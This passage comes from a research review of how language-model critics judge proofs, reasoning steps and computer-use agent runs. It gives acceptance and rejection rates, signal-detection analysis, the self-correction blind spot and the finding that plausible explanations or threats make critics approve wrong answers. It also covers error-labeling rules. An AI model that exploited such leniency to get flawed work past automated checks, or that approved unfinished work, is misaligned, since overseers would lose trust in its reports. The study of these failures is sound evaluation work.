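DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, partly by luck, because its mistakes largely canceled out. It wrongly passed about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed about 8%. It was the harshest of the seven critics towards good proofs but still accepted 88% of them. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest critic, passed 38% of the bad proofs.

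The MMErroR results suggested that Llama 4 Maverick also often approves flawed reasoning about pictures. MMErroR contains no correct reasoning, but the proof results include both correct and flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick approves nearly all of them.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured leniency in points. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lose a chosen number of points, producing 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. They tested 20 models and compared four in detail, giving those four both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

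| Critic | Average mark compared with the experts' mark |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.24 too high |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.73 too high |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.35 too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 too low |

Two human annotators who marked the same solution differed by 0.62 points on average, but neither was consistently more generous, so the net difference was only 0.08 points. All four models have much larger net errors. Ospanov and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other prompts, and each model erred in the same direction every time. Average errors are still weaker evidence than separate acceptance and rejection rates, because a critic that gave every proof the same middling mark could have an average error of zero while being too generous to bad proofs and too harsh on good ones.

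### Recordings of computer-use agents

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent critics. The critics judge runs by computer-use agents, models that click, type and issue commands to carry out tasks on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu desktops. Three people also judged each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Of the 1,019 runs, 440 succeeded and 579 failed.

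Sun and colleagues gave 27 critics the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, but no reference answer. They also made a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed.

| Critic | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Successful runs accepted, hard set | Failed runs rejected, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 89% | 70% | 70% |
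| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 88% | 66% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 86% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 80% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 92% | 30% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 87% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 69% | 91% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99% | 55% | 98% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 46% | 99% | 2% |

The strongest critics are almost as likely to reject a successful run as to approve a failed one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, approved 11% to 12% of the failed runs and rejected 8% to 9% of the successful ones. GPT-4o, the best critic in VISCO, approved 31% of the failed runs here, so the strongest critics have improved a lot since 2024.

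But some newer models are more lenient than older ones. The Qwen3-VL models approved far more of the failed runs than GPT-4o, which came out more than a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also more lenient than Claude Haiku 4.5, although it is newer and generally stronger.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the wrong verdicts by type, and two thirds were approvals of an unfinished task. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all critics, and by about two to one among the strongest critics. Some of this imbalance comes from the mix of runs. There were 579 chances to approve a failed run and 440 to reject a successful one, so a critic equally likely to make either error when given the chance would have a ratio of 1.3 to one.

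Sun and colleagues report that approving an unfinished task was the most common error of every critic and made up at least 48% of each one's mistakes. By their own rates, this can't be true of GPT-5.2. It wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and wrongly approved about 45 failed ones, so wrong approvals of all kinds were only 28% of its mistakes. The claim may refer only to the seven representative critics for which they show the breakdown. Even so, 23 of the 27 critics leaned towards approval, meaning that they accepted a larger share of the successful runs than they rejected of the failed ones.

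### Critics that reject too much

The other four are GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5. GPT-5 is nearly balanced on the full set (87% and 88%), so it hardly counts as strict. GPT-5.2 is clearly strict. Someone using it to collect successful runs for training would get few false successes but lose more than a quarter of the real ones.

Strictness doesn't necessarily carry over from one task to another. GPT-5.2 rejected 27% of the successful computer runs, while the more powerful GPT-5.2 Pro rejected only about 9% of the good proofs in QEDBench. The two versions may differ as critics, but the tasks also have different requirements. In OSReward, for instance, a run counts as failed if the agent gives the right answer without checking it on the computer, and the critics are told this rule. A critic that applied it too readily would reject many successful runs.

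In the comparison with Jev discussed earlier, Astra, a newer model, was too strict on balance, at least when it was given the source documents. The published figures imply that it accepted about 73% of the claims that the documents supported and rejected about 86% of those that they did not.

QEDBench seems to show that the same critic can be lenient in one branch of mathematics and harsh in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were also slightly too harsh on proofs about algorithms.

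Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept standard steps without a full derivation, while language models require every detail. They may well be right, but a critic that applied the same standards in both fields could also show this reversal, because the quality of the proofs differs so much between them. They describe the performance of the best proof writers in complex analysis as nearly saturated, while in combinatorics one of the five models produced acceptable proofs for only 9% of the problems.

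Take a critic that always accepts 90% of good proofs and rejects 60% of bad ones, and let it judge 100 proofs in each of two fields:

| Field | Good proofs | Bad proofs | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good proofs | 95 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 too few passes |
| Mostly bad proofs | 30 | 70 | 3 | 28 | 25 too many passes |

The critic looks harsh in one field and very lenient in the other, although its acceptance and rejection rates are the same in both. Either this effect or a real change in strictness could produce a difference in average scores, so telling them apart requires the two rates for each field.

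DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model that gave olympiad proofs too few points, is a better example of a harsh grader because it graded the same 48 solutions as the three generous models. It also agreed more closely with the experts, scoring 0.59 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The other three models scored between 0.20 and 0.45.

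### When leniency appears

The ability of the critic matters most. In Hard2Verify, critics that are better at solving difficult mathematics problems generally rank higher, and the rejection rate falls steeply from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Size does not predict this ability well. gpt-oss-20B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, rejected 57% of the wrong steps, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B rejected 10%. Qwen3-VL-235B approved almost every failed run in the hard set of OSReward, although it is well over the 70 billion parameters at which Wu and colleagues thought critical ability appears.

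Critics do worse on harder material, usually by approving more flawed solutions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the same kind of task in Hard2Verify, where it accepted 98% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 1% of the flawed ones. How well critics catch errors also depends on which model made them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, more easily than errors by the other two.

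Harder problems do not always make critics more lenient, however. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. On Hard2Verify, it rejected 78% of the flawed solutions but located the error in only 28%, and it also rejected 44% of the correct solutions.

An even clearer example comes from the hard set of OSReward, where GPT-4o accepted 90.7% of the successful runs and rejected 17.2% of the failed ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 30.2% and rejected 77.3%. Each pair adds up to about 108%, and guessing would give 100%, so both critics were close to guessing and about equally bad at telling success from failure. GPT-4o mostly guessed "success", while GPT-5.2 mostly guessed "failure". On hard cases, critics seem to lose the ability to tell good work from bad, so their verdicts depend on their default answer, which for most critics is approval.

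The hard set also exaggerates how often critics approve failed runs in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues deliberately raised the share of failures in it and looked for failed runs whose records look like those of completed tasks. A critic that relies on appearances will approve such runs more often than it approves typical failures.

Critics can be lenient even on simple material. The student programs in the study by Jain and colleagues were beginners' exercises, yet most critics accepted more than three quarters of the invalid feedback. To spot bad feedback, a critic has to work out what the student was trying to do, what the code actually does and whether the suggested fix would help, which can be hard even when the exercise is easy.

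The studies do not settle whether critics are more lenient when they have no reference answer. Critics worked without one in Hard2Verify, OSReward and the study of student programs, but none of these studies compared them with critics that had one. The olympiad study did, with mixed results. Giving critics a reference solution and a marking scheme improved their agreement with the experts on average, but two of the smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed with the experts more when they had neither.

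More surprisingly, the reference material made two models more generous. Ospanov and colleagues tested them on a larger collection of flawed proofs, which a language model had made by inserting errors into reference solutions:

| Critic | Average error in marks, with reference and marking scheme | Average error in marks, with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.23 too high | 0.63 too high |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.54 too high | 3.40 too low |

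The models answered without a separate reasoning phase, and neither was a good critic under these conditions. Without the reference material, Qwen3.5-27B's marks agreed with the true marks slightly less than chance would predict, so its severity did not reflect better judgment.

The way the flawed proofs were made may explain why the reference solution made the models more generous. Each one is an altered version of the reference solution and closely follows it except at the errors, so a critic that mainly checks whether the two look alike will give it a high mark. If this is the reason, the effect should shrink or disappear for flawed proofs that use a different approach from the reference solution.

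## Why do critics approve flawed work?

A critic may be unable to tell flawed work from correct work. Or it may tell them apart fairly well but have a lenient threshold, so that it approves anything that doesn't look clearly wrong.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyze yes-or-no judgments made under uncertainty. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) applies it to critics that judge answers about pictures.

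The theory assumes each piece of work gives the critic an impression of how sound it is. Correct work makes a better impression on average, but some flawed work looks better than some correct work. The critic approves work when the impression it makes is above a fixed threshold. The critic's *sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and flawed work, in standard deviations. Its *criterion*, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A criterion of 0 is neutral, negative values are lenient and positive values are strict.

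If $a$ is the acceptance rate on correct work and $r$ is the rejection rate on flawed work, then

$$d' = z(a) + z(r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(r) - z(a)\,]$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$.

A critic of student feedback that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback has a sensitivity of about 1.08 and a criterion of about −1.21, since $z(0.96) = 1.75$ and $z(0.25) = -0.67$. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts 83.8% of valid feedback and rejects 53.5% of invalid feedback, has a sensitivity of about 1.07 and a criterion of about −0.45. The two are almost equally good at telling valid feedback from invalid, but Gemini rejects more because its threshold is stricter.

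These values are calculated from the published rates; Jain and colleagues did not calculate them. The 96% and 25% are only bounds on the rates for most of the critics. A critic with rates of 98% and 10% would have a sensitivity of 0.77, clearly below Gemini's.

The critics differed on the sum of the two rates minus 100, which was 37 for Gemini and 21 for the lenient critic. That score changes with the threshold even if sensitivity stays the same. With a neutral threshold, either critic would accept about 70% of valid feedback and reject about 70% of invalid feedback, for a score of about 41.

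The same arithmetic works for the critics in Hard2Verify (steps in competition mathematics) and OSReward (recordings of computer-use agents):

| Critic | Material | Correct work accepted | Flawed work rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mathematics steps | 94% | 79% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | mathematics steps | 95% | 62% | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mathematics steps | 98% | 44% | 1.9 | −1.1 |
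| GPT-4.1 | mathematics steps | 98% | 14% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | agent runs, full set | 91% | 89% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | agent runs, full set | 97% | 69% | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | agent runs, hard set | 70% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | agent runs, hard set | 91% | 17% | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | agent runs, hard set | 30% | 77% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both explanations matter. Claude Sonnet 4 rejects far fewer wrong steps than gpt-oss-120B, mostly because of its threshold. On the full set of agent runs, GPT-4o is nearly as sensitive as Claude Opus 4.8, and with the same threshold as Opus it would reject about 87% of the failed runs. GPT-4.1 has trouble telling wrong steps from correct ones. With a neutral threshold, it would reject about 69% of the wrong steps in competition mathematics, but also 31% of the correct ones. On the hard set of agent runs, no threshold would make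 GPT-4o a good critic.

A critic can also have good sensitivity but a threshold that is much too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same theory to language models that oversee recommendations. In one case it describes, the overseer rejected 99% of wrong recommendations but also 58% of correct ones, which implies a sensitivity of 2.1 and a criterion of +1.3. Because an overseer that rejects almost everything will also catch most errors, the study checks whether each rejection identifies the requirement that the recommendation violated.

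All these values depend on the assumption that impressions of correct and flawed work follow normal curves with the same spread. A single pair of rates can't show whether that is true, so small differences in sensitivity mean little.

### Expecting few errors

A lenient threshold isn't necessarily a mistake when errors are rare. Under the same assumptions, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts is

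$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of flawed work. About 7.6% of the student feedback was invalid, so for a critic with a sensitivity of 1.08 the best threshold is about −2.3. The typical critic, at around −1.2, was stricter than that. Its low rejection rate is a problem for anyone who needs to find the bad feedback, but it could be a sensible response to the fact that bad feedback is rare.

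This defense doesn't work for GPT-4.1 in competition mathematics, where 42% of the steps were wrong. Its best threshold there would be about −0.3, but its actual threshold was −1.6, which would suit material with only 18% of the steps wrong. Critics may expect as few errors in hard material as in easier material.

A critic's expectation of how often work fails affects its verdicts most when it can hardly tell good work from bad. On the hard set of agent runs, GPT-4o's threshold would be the best one if about 40% of the runs had failed, and GPT-5.2's if about 54% had. A small difference in expectations would therefore be enough to produce their opposite leanings, though the calculation doesn't show that either model has such an expectation.

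### Training that encourages agreement

Wu and colleagues suggest a different cause for the reluctance to reject in VISCO. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, typically encourages it to agree with the user. Vision-language models also tend to answer "yes" too often to yes-or-no questions, and approving a flawed answer could be part of the same bias. They take this explanation from two earlier papers and do not test it.

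A direct test would train copies of one model on data with different shares of disagreement and measure both rates for each copy. Some indirect evidence from other experiments doesn't fit the simplest version of the idea. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models correct errors in a user's message more readily than the same errors in their own replies. If critics approved flawed work out of deference to users, they should instead be especially lenient towards the user's errors. GPT-5.2's strictness on agent runs is also hard to explain if instruction tuning always makes critics lenient. Agreement in the training data may still contribute, but it can't be the only factor.

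### Errors in the model's own reply

Tsui tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. For example, a model may immediately correct the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appears in the user's message, but stop without correcting it when the model's own reply begins with it.

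The *self-correction blind spot* measures the difference:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

One model reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%.

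Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with inserted mistakes, and 448 mathematics solutions with real mistakes by language models. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the errors. But every item contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

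The blind spot can't explain most of the leniency described so far, because critics usually receive the work in the user's message, where Tsui's models did better. It is more relevant to a model meant to notice its own mistakes as it writes. Even there, the size of the effect depends on the inserted errors. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the errors they missed, a lack of knowledge is at least as plausible an explanation as a failure to use it.

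Tsui attributes the effect to whether the text appears as the user's or the model's, not to who wrote it, since the models had not written the inserted errors. In the main test by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini wrote all of the answers and was also one of the 14 critics. It rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers when it saw them without an explanation, the lowest rate of any critic, against an average of 42.4%. It also rejected only 7.1% of the correct answers, compared with 23.3% on average. From these figures, its sensitivity was close to that of an average critic, but its threshold was much more lenient. This fits the idea that models are less strict with their own work, but it is only one model, and Cai and colleagues did not set out to test this.

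The evidence that training data cause the blind spot is stronger than the evidence about agreement. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in the examples used to train models. In five common datasets for ordinary instruction tuning, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. The test was largely mathematics, but more than 98% of the training examples were not, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did better with errors in their own replies.

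Tsui also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He calculated the average difference between the models' internal states when the error was in their own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting this difference as the models processed errors in their own replies made them correct more of them, while random changes of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" hardly changed the internal states along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

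Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and use a matrix to describe how the disturbance changes as the model writes. The spectral radius $\rho$ of this matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, the disturbance eventually dies out when the matrix acts on it repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" works exactly when its relative effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, satisfies

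$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Their estimates of $\rho$ are above 1 for two ordinary models and below 1 for two reasoning models, which matches the pattern of blind spots. But the argument has serious gaps:

- When $\rho \geq 1$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with an effect would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the condition is vacuous there, but that is exactly where they say the blind spot occurs.
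- They explain the success of "Wait" with $\rho = 0.95$, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot.
- Their proof derives that $\kappa$ must be *below* the threshold and then concludes that it must be above it.
- They assume that a user's error enters the model as fixed text while the model's own error enters as an internal disturbance. In Tsui's experiment, both were fixed text and only the role was different.

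The estimates may still be a useful predictor if other researchers can reproduce them, but the theory doesn't explain why the blind spot exists.

### Plausible explanations

Cai and colleagues found a cause that applies more directly to critics. They gave 14 critics a picture, a question and an answer, and asked for one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They varied only the explanation accompanying each of the 180 answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 correct.

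| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| short justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Critics rejected fewer answers, both correct and wrong, when they saw an explanation. On average, their criterion moved towards approval by 0.39 to 0.45, while their sensitivity showed no clear change. This is good evidence for a shift in threshold, because the same critics judged the same answers with and without explanations. Even when a critic had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", the same critic accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation.

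Critics of step-by-step reasoning always see an explanation, because the reasoning they judge is one, so they may be more lenient than the same models would be if they saw only the final answer. But explanations account for only part of the leniency. The average rates imply a criterion of about −0.5 with no explanation and about −0.8 with a short justification, so more than half of the leniency is present even without an explanation.

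Two control conditions help show what matters about the explanation. Generic text that looked like an explanation but was unrelated to the question made critics very slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from another question in the same field made all 14 critics stricter, and they rejected 30.7 percentage points more of the correct answers. Critics therefore seem to respond to whether the explanation supports the answer, not just to the presence of text. When the explanation does support the answer, they seem to put too little weight on whether it matches the picture.

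Persuasive language made no further difference. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and had three language models rate how much rhetoric each argument contained. The ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections. Threats and dense factual information were at opposite ends of the scale, but each reduced the rejection of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points.

When they saw an explanation, open models rejected about 20 points fewer of the wrong answers, and four of the six proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more. Gemini's threshold for rejecting an answer barely changed. Luna became better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, although on a separate set of questions it too became more lenient. The test included only 96 wrong answers, so a change of a few points in a single critic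 could easily be due to chance.

Most of the damage did not show up in accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the critics also stopped rejecting some correct answers.

### Confident wording

Critics might also mistake confidence for correctness. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VLRMBench* by having GPT-4o introduce errors into some steps of reasoning about pictures. They made a second version in which the wrong steps also contained assertive words such as "definitely" and "undoubtedly". Their published prompt for this version forbids adding facts or arguments, or changing the correct steps.

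The scores below are a version of F1 that gives more weight to whichever kind of step is rarer.

| Critic | Plain wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average of open models below 10 billion parameters | 37.4 | 30.6 |
| Average of open models from 10 to 40 billion | 52.2 | 51.2 |
| Average of open models above 40 billion | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.8 | 70.4 |
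| InternVL2.5-38B | 61.0 | 62.6 |

Confident wording hurt the small models most. The larger open models lost only about one point on average, and a few improved slightly. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best critics in the study, lost five points.

The test has some weaknesses as evidence about leniency. The score doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, although missed errors are the more likely cause of a drop because the correct steps were unchanged. Some of the small models also had trouble with the task itself. In one published example with nine steps, Qwen2.5-VL-3B returned dozens of verdicts. The assertive words also appeared only in wrong steps, so a critic could have used them to spot errors, which would hide some of the effect. A better test would add the same words to correct steps.

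These models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer results from Cai and colleagues suggest something similar. An explanation that supported the answer made most critics more lenient, but extra rhetoric did not.

### Is the verdict settled before the check?

Many critics write out their checks before giving a verdict, which should help them find errors. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the checks by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were often superficial. When the critic missed an error, it tended to repeat the wrong calculation and call it correct. In one solution, it accepted that $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ equals $x + 44$, when the correct result is $x + 59$. When it rejected a correct step, it often treated a minor wording issue as an error. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the critic's tendency to approve or reject might already be set before it wrote the check, which would then only justify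 the verdict.

They tested whether they could change the verdict at that point. The critic writes one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. At every point in the text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which influences what the model writes next. The experiment used the hidden states at the blank lines:

1. The researchers took 500 flawed solutions and had the critic check each one 16 times, with some randomness in what it wrote.
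2. They kept the solutions that the critic had approved at least once and had also rejected at least once at the right step. Differences between approvals and rejections could then not simply come from a difference in the difficulty of the solutions.
3. In each of these checks, they found the paragraph about the wrong step and recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before it.
4. They averaged the hidden states that came before correct rejections, and separately those that came before mistaken approvals. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction for making the critic stricter:

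$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{rejected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{approved}}$$

5. They then had the critic check new solutions and added a multiple $\alpha$ of this difference to the hidden state $h$ at every blank line, keeping the length of $h$ the same:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{h + \alpha\, d_{\text{strict}}}{\lVert h + \alpha\, d_{\text{strict}} \rVert}$$

Zhou and colleagues used 500 correct solutions to find a direction for leniency in the same way. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the critic approved 33.3% fewer flawed solutions at the best setting for strictness and rejected 56.5% fewer correct solutions at the best setting for leniency. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of the model's 36.

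The written checks changed as well. With the stricter setting, the critic found the mistake in the example above and gave the right result, so it had been able to do the calculation all along. But a stronger push towards strictness also cost it correct solutions. In a comparison across ProcessBench, applying the strict direction everywhere greatly reduced the acceptance rate on correct work, as one would expect if it mainly moves the threshold. (Zhou and colleagues developed a more selective method to limit this cost.)

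The experiment shows that the hidden state just before a check can influence the verdict, but not that the verdict is normally settled there. Zhou and colleagues say only that it may be. The critic has read the whole solution before it reaches the blank line, so the hidden state could reflect a real but unwritten check of the step. It could also reflect what the critic has written so far. In repeated checks of the same solution, only the critic's own earlier paragraphs differ before the blank line, so a harsher start could lead to a harsher verdict. In either case, the experiment doesn't explain why the critic tends to approve in the first place. The reductions of 33.3% and 56.5% are also the best results from a search over several layers and strengths, so they probably overstate the reductions on new material.

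Another limit is that Zhou and colleagues found the strict direction using only solutions on which the critic wavered, which leaves out errors that it missed all 16 times. Such errors may be common on hard material. When Qwen3-8B, this time in its reasoning mode, checked the solutions in Hard2Verify, it found the first wrong step in 18.0% of the flawed ones. A majority vote over eight checks raised this only to 18.8%, although it raised the acceptance rate on correct solutions from 78.6% to 92.1%. If most of the missed errors had been occasional slips, the vote would have caught many of them. The critic apparently missed most of these errors more often than it found them, and for many of them a lack of ability is a simpler explanation than a lenient threshold.

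## When does an early error make a later step wrong?

A critic exaggerates the spread of an error if it rejects more later steps than it should. How many it should reject depends on the rule for labeling steps after an error, which varies between benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found that errors clustered more in critics' verdicts than in human labels, but the size of that difference depends partly on how the annotators labeled inherited errors, such as step 3 of the bakery solution.

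### Judging each step by itself

VISCO instructs critics to judge each step in isolation. Under this rule, a later step is wrong only if it contains a mistake of its own, whether or not an earlier step was wrong.

A program can do this kind of check for plain arithmetic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) looked for signs of faulty reasoning inside a language model and used a parser to check steps such as "15 + 7 = 22".

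Most steps are less self-contained than that. Step 3 of the bakery solution combines a correct calculation with a false claim about the rolls, so a critic could arguably follow VISCO's prompt whether it approved or rejected the step.

A true statement can also rest on a false one. Suppose the model had written, "80 is more than 70, so the bakery baked more rolls than it sold." The conclusion is true because the bakery baked 90 rolls, not 80, but the model used the wrong number to reach it. A critic that checks only the conclusion would miss this error.

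### Stopping at the first error

ProcessBench leaves the steps after the first error unlabeled. A related approach labels steps one at a time but discards everything after the first mistake. Earlier work dealt with inherited errors by discarding these steps, according to *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025).

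Like ProcessBench, this approach can't detect exaggerated error propagation. Both also discard a lot of data, because models often make their first error early. For *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,872 pieces of reasoning about sound recordings, with about six steps each. The first errors were concentrated around steps 2 and 3. In a six-step piece, discarding everything after such an error removes three or four steps.

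### Following the error to the steps that depend on it

Mukherjee and colleagues give inherited errors a label of their own in PERL, a dataset of step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They count as premises only the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the current one. Their method for finding errors then has three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
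2. The model checks each step by itself for mathematical mistakes, and together with its premises for logical ones. A step that fails either check has a native error.
3. Any remaining step with at least one incorrect premise becomes an "accumulation error", their term for an inherited error.

By their definition, a step is correct only if its premises are also correct, so a step can pass on an error it inherited. A sixth step that divided the 10 remaining rolls between two shelves would also contain an inherited error, because its premise, step 3, inherited one from the faulty multiplication in step 2.

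The list of premises is the weak point. OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference labels for PERL, and two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand. They found problems with the premises in 4 samples, typically steps that didn't belong on the list, and problems with the error labels in 5.

If a step's list of premises includes an extra one that is wrong, stage 3 labels a correct step as an inherited error. Mukherjee and colleagues consider extra premises harmless because one can still verify the step, but an overlong list can by itself exaggerate error propagation. This could happen often with weaker models. On competition problems, about 31% of the premises that GPT-4o listed were not in the reference labels.

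Hard2Verify also accounts for steps that depend on an earlier error, but it labels them simply as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues told annotators not to give credit for "error carried forward", the practice in school exams of accepting correct work that starts from an earlier wrong result. They chose this rule because a competition proof must be entirely correct to earn full marks.

Under the rule, a later step can still be correct if it doesn't depend on the error. Even so, the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify contain almost five wrong steps each on average, and the labels don't show how many of these are new mistakes.

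The critics' instructions also differ slightly from the annotators'. Annotators had to check that a step's conclusions follow from earlier *correct* steps, whereas the critics' prompt requires a step to be consistent with *all* earlier steps. Suppose step 3 of the bakery solution left out the 80 and read, "90 − 70 = 20, so 20 rolls are left." An annotator could accept this, because 90 follows from the six trays of 15 in step 1. A critic that followed its prompt literally would have to reject it for contradicting step 2. That rejection would look like exaggerated error propagation, but it would be caused by the prompt.

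### Counting only errors that affect the answer

AudioProcessBench has a more forgiving rule. A step is wrong only if it makes a false claim that a later step relies on to reach the final answer or that appears in the answer itself. A later step is wrong if it uses an earlier false claim to advance the argument, for example to rule out an answer choice. A step that corrects, abandons or only restates the claim counts as correct.

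Two additions to the bakery solution show how AudioProcessBench differs from Hard2Verify. If the model wrote "So we have 80 rolls to work with" after step 2, AudioProcessBench could accept this as a restatement, while Hard2Verify would count it as wrong. If the model ended by remarking that 9 hours is more than half a day, AudioProcessBench would ignore the mistake because nothing depends on it. Hard2Verify would count it, since its annotators had to record every error, however minor.

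Under this rule, whether a step is wrong can depend on later steps, so a critic that judges each step as soon as the model writes it can't yet determine whether a false claim will matter.

The rule also affects the statistics on error types, because an inherited error usually gets the same type as the original. If a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the audio and later uses it to choose an answer, both steps count as mistakes about which sounds are present. This helps explain why only 8.6% of the wrong steps in AudioProcessBench are classed as reasoning errors.

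Critics don't always learn such a rule from written instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested critics with and without worked examples and scored them on finding the first error and on finding all errors. Only the second task requires critics to decide how to treat inherited errors.

| Critic | First error, without examples | First error, with examples | All errors, without examples | All errors, with examples |
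|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.3 | 35.5 | 31.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55.7 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 25.1 | 8.2 | 48.2 | 27.3 |

The examples helped Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B much more with finding all errors than with finding the first one. Some of their mistakes without examples may therefore have come from misapplying the rule. The examples could also have made these critics stricter or more lenient overall, which would affect the two scores differently. Gemini improved about equally on both tasks, and the older Qwen2-Audio did much worse with examples.

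### One solution under six rules

The table shows how each rule would label the bakery solution.

| Step | In isolation (VISCO) | First error only (ProcessBench) | Discard after first error | Separate label (PERL) | Dependent steps wrong (Hard2Verify) | Wrong if used (AudioProcessBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
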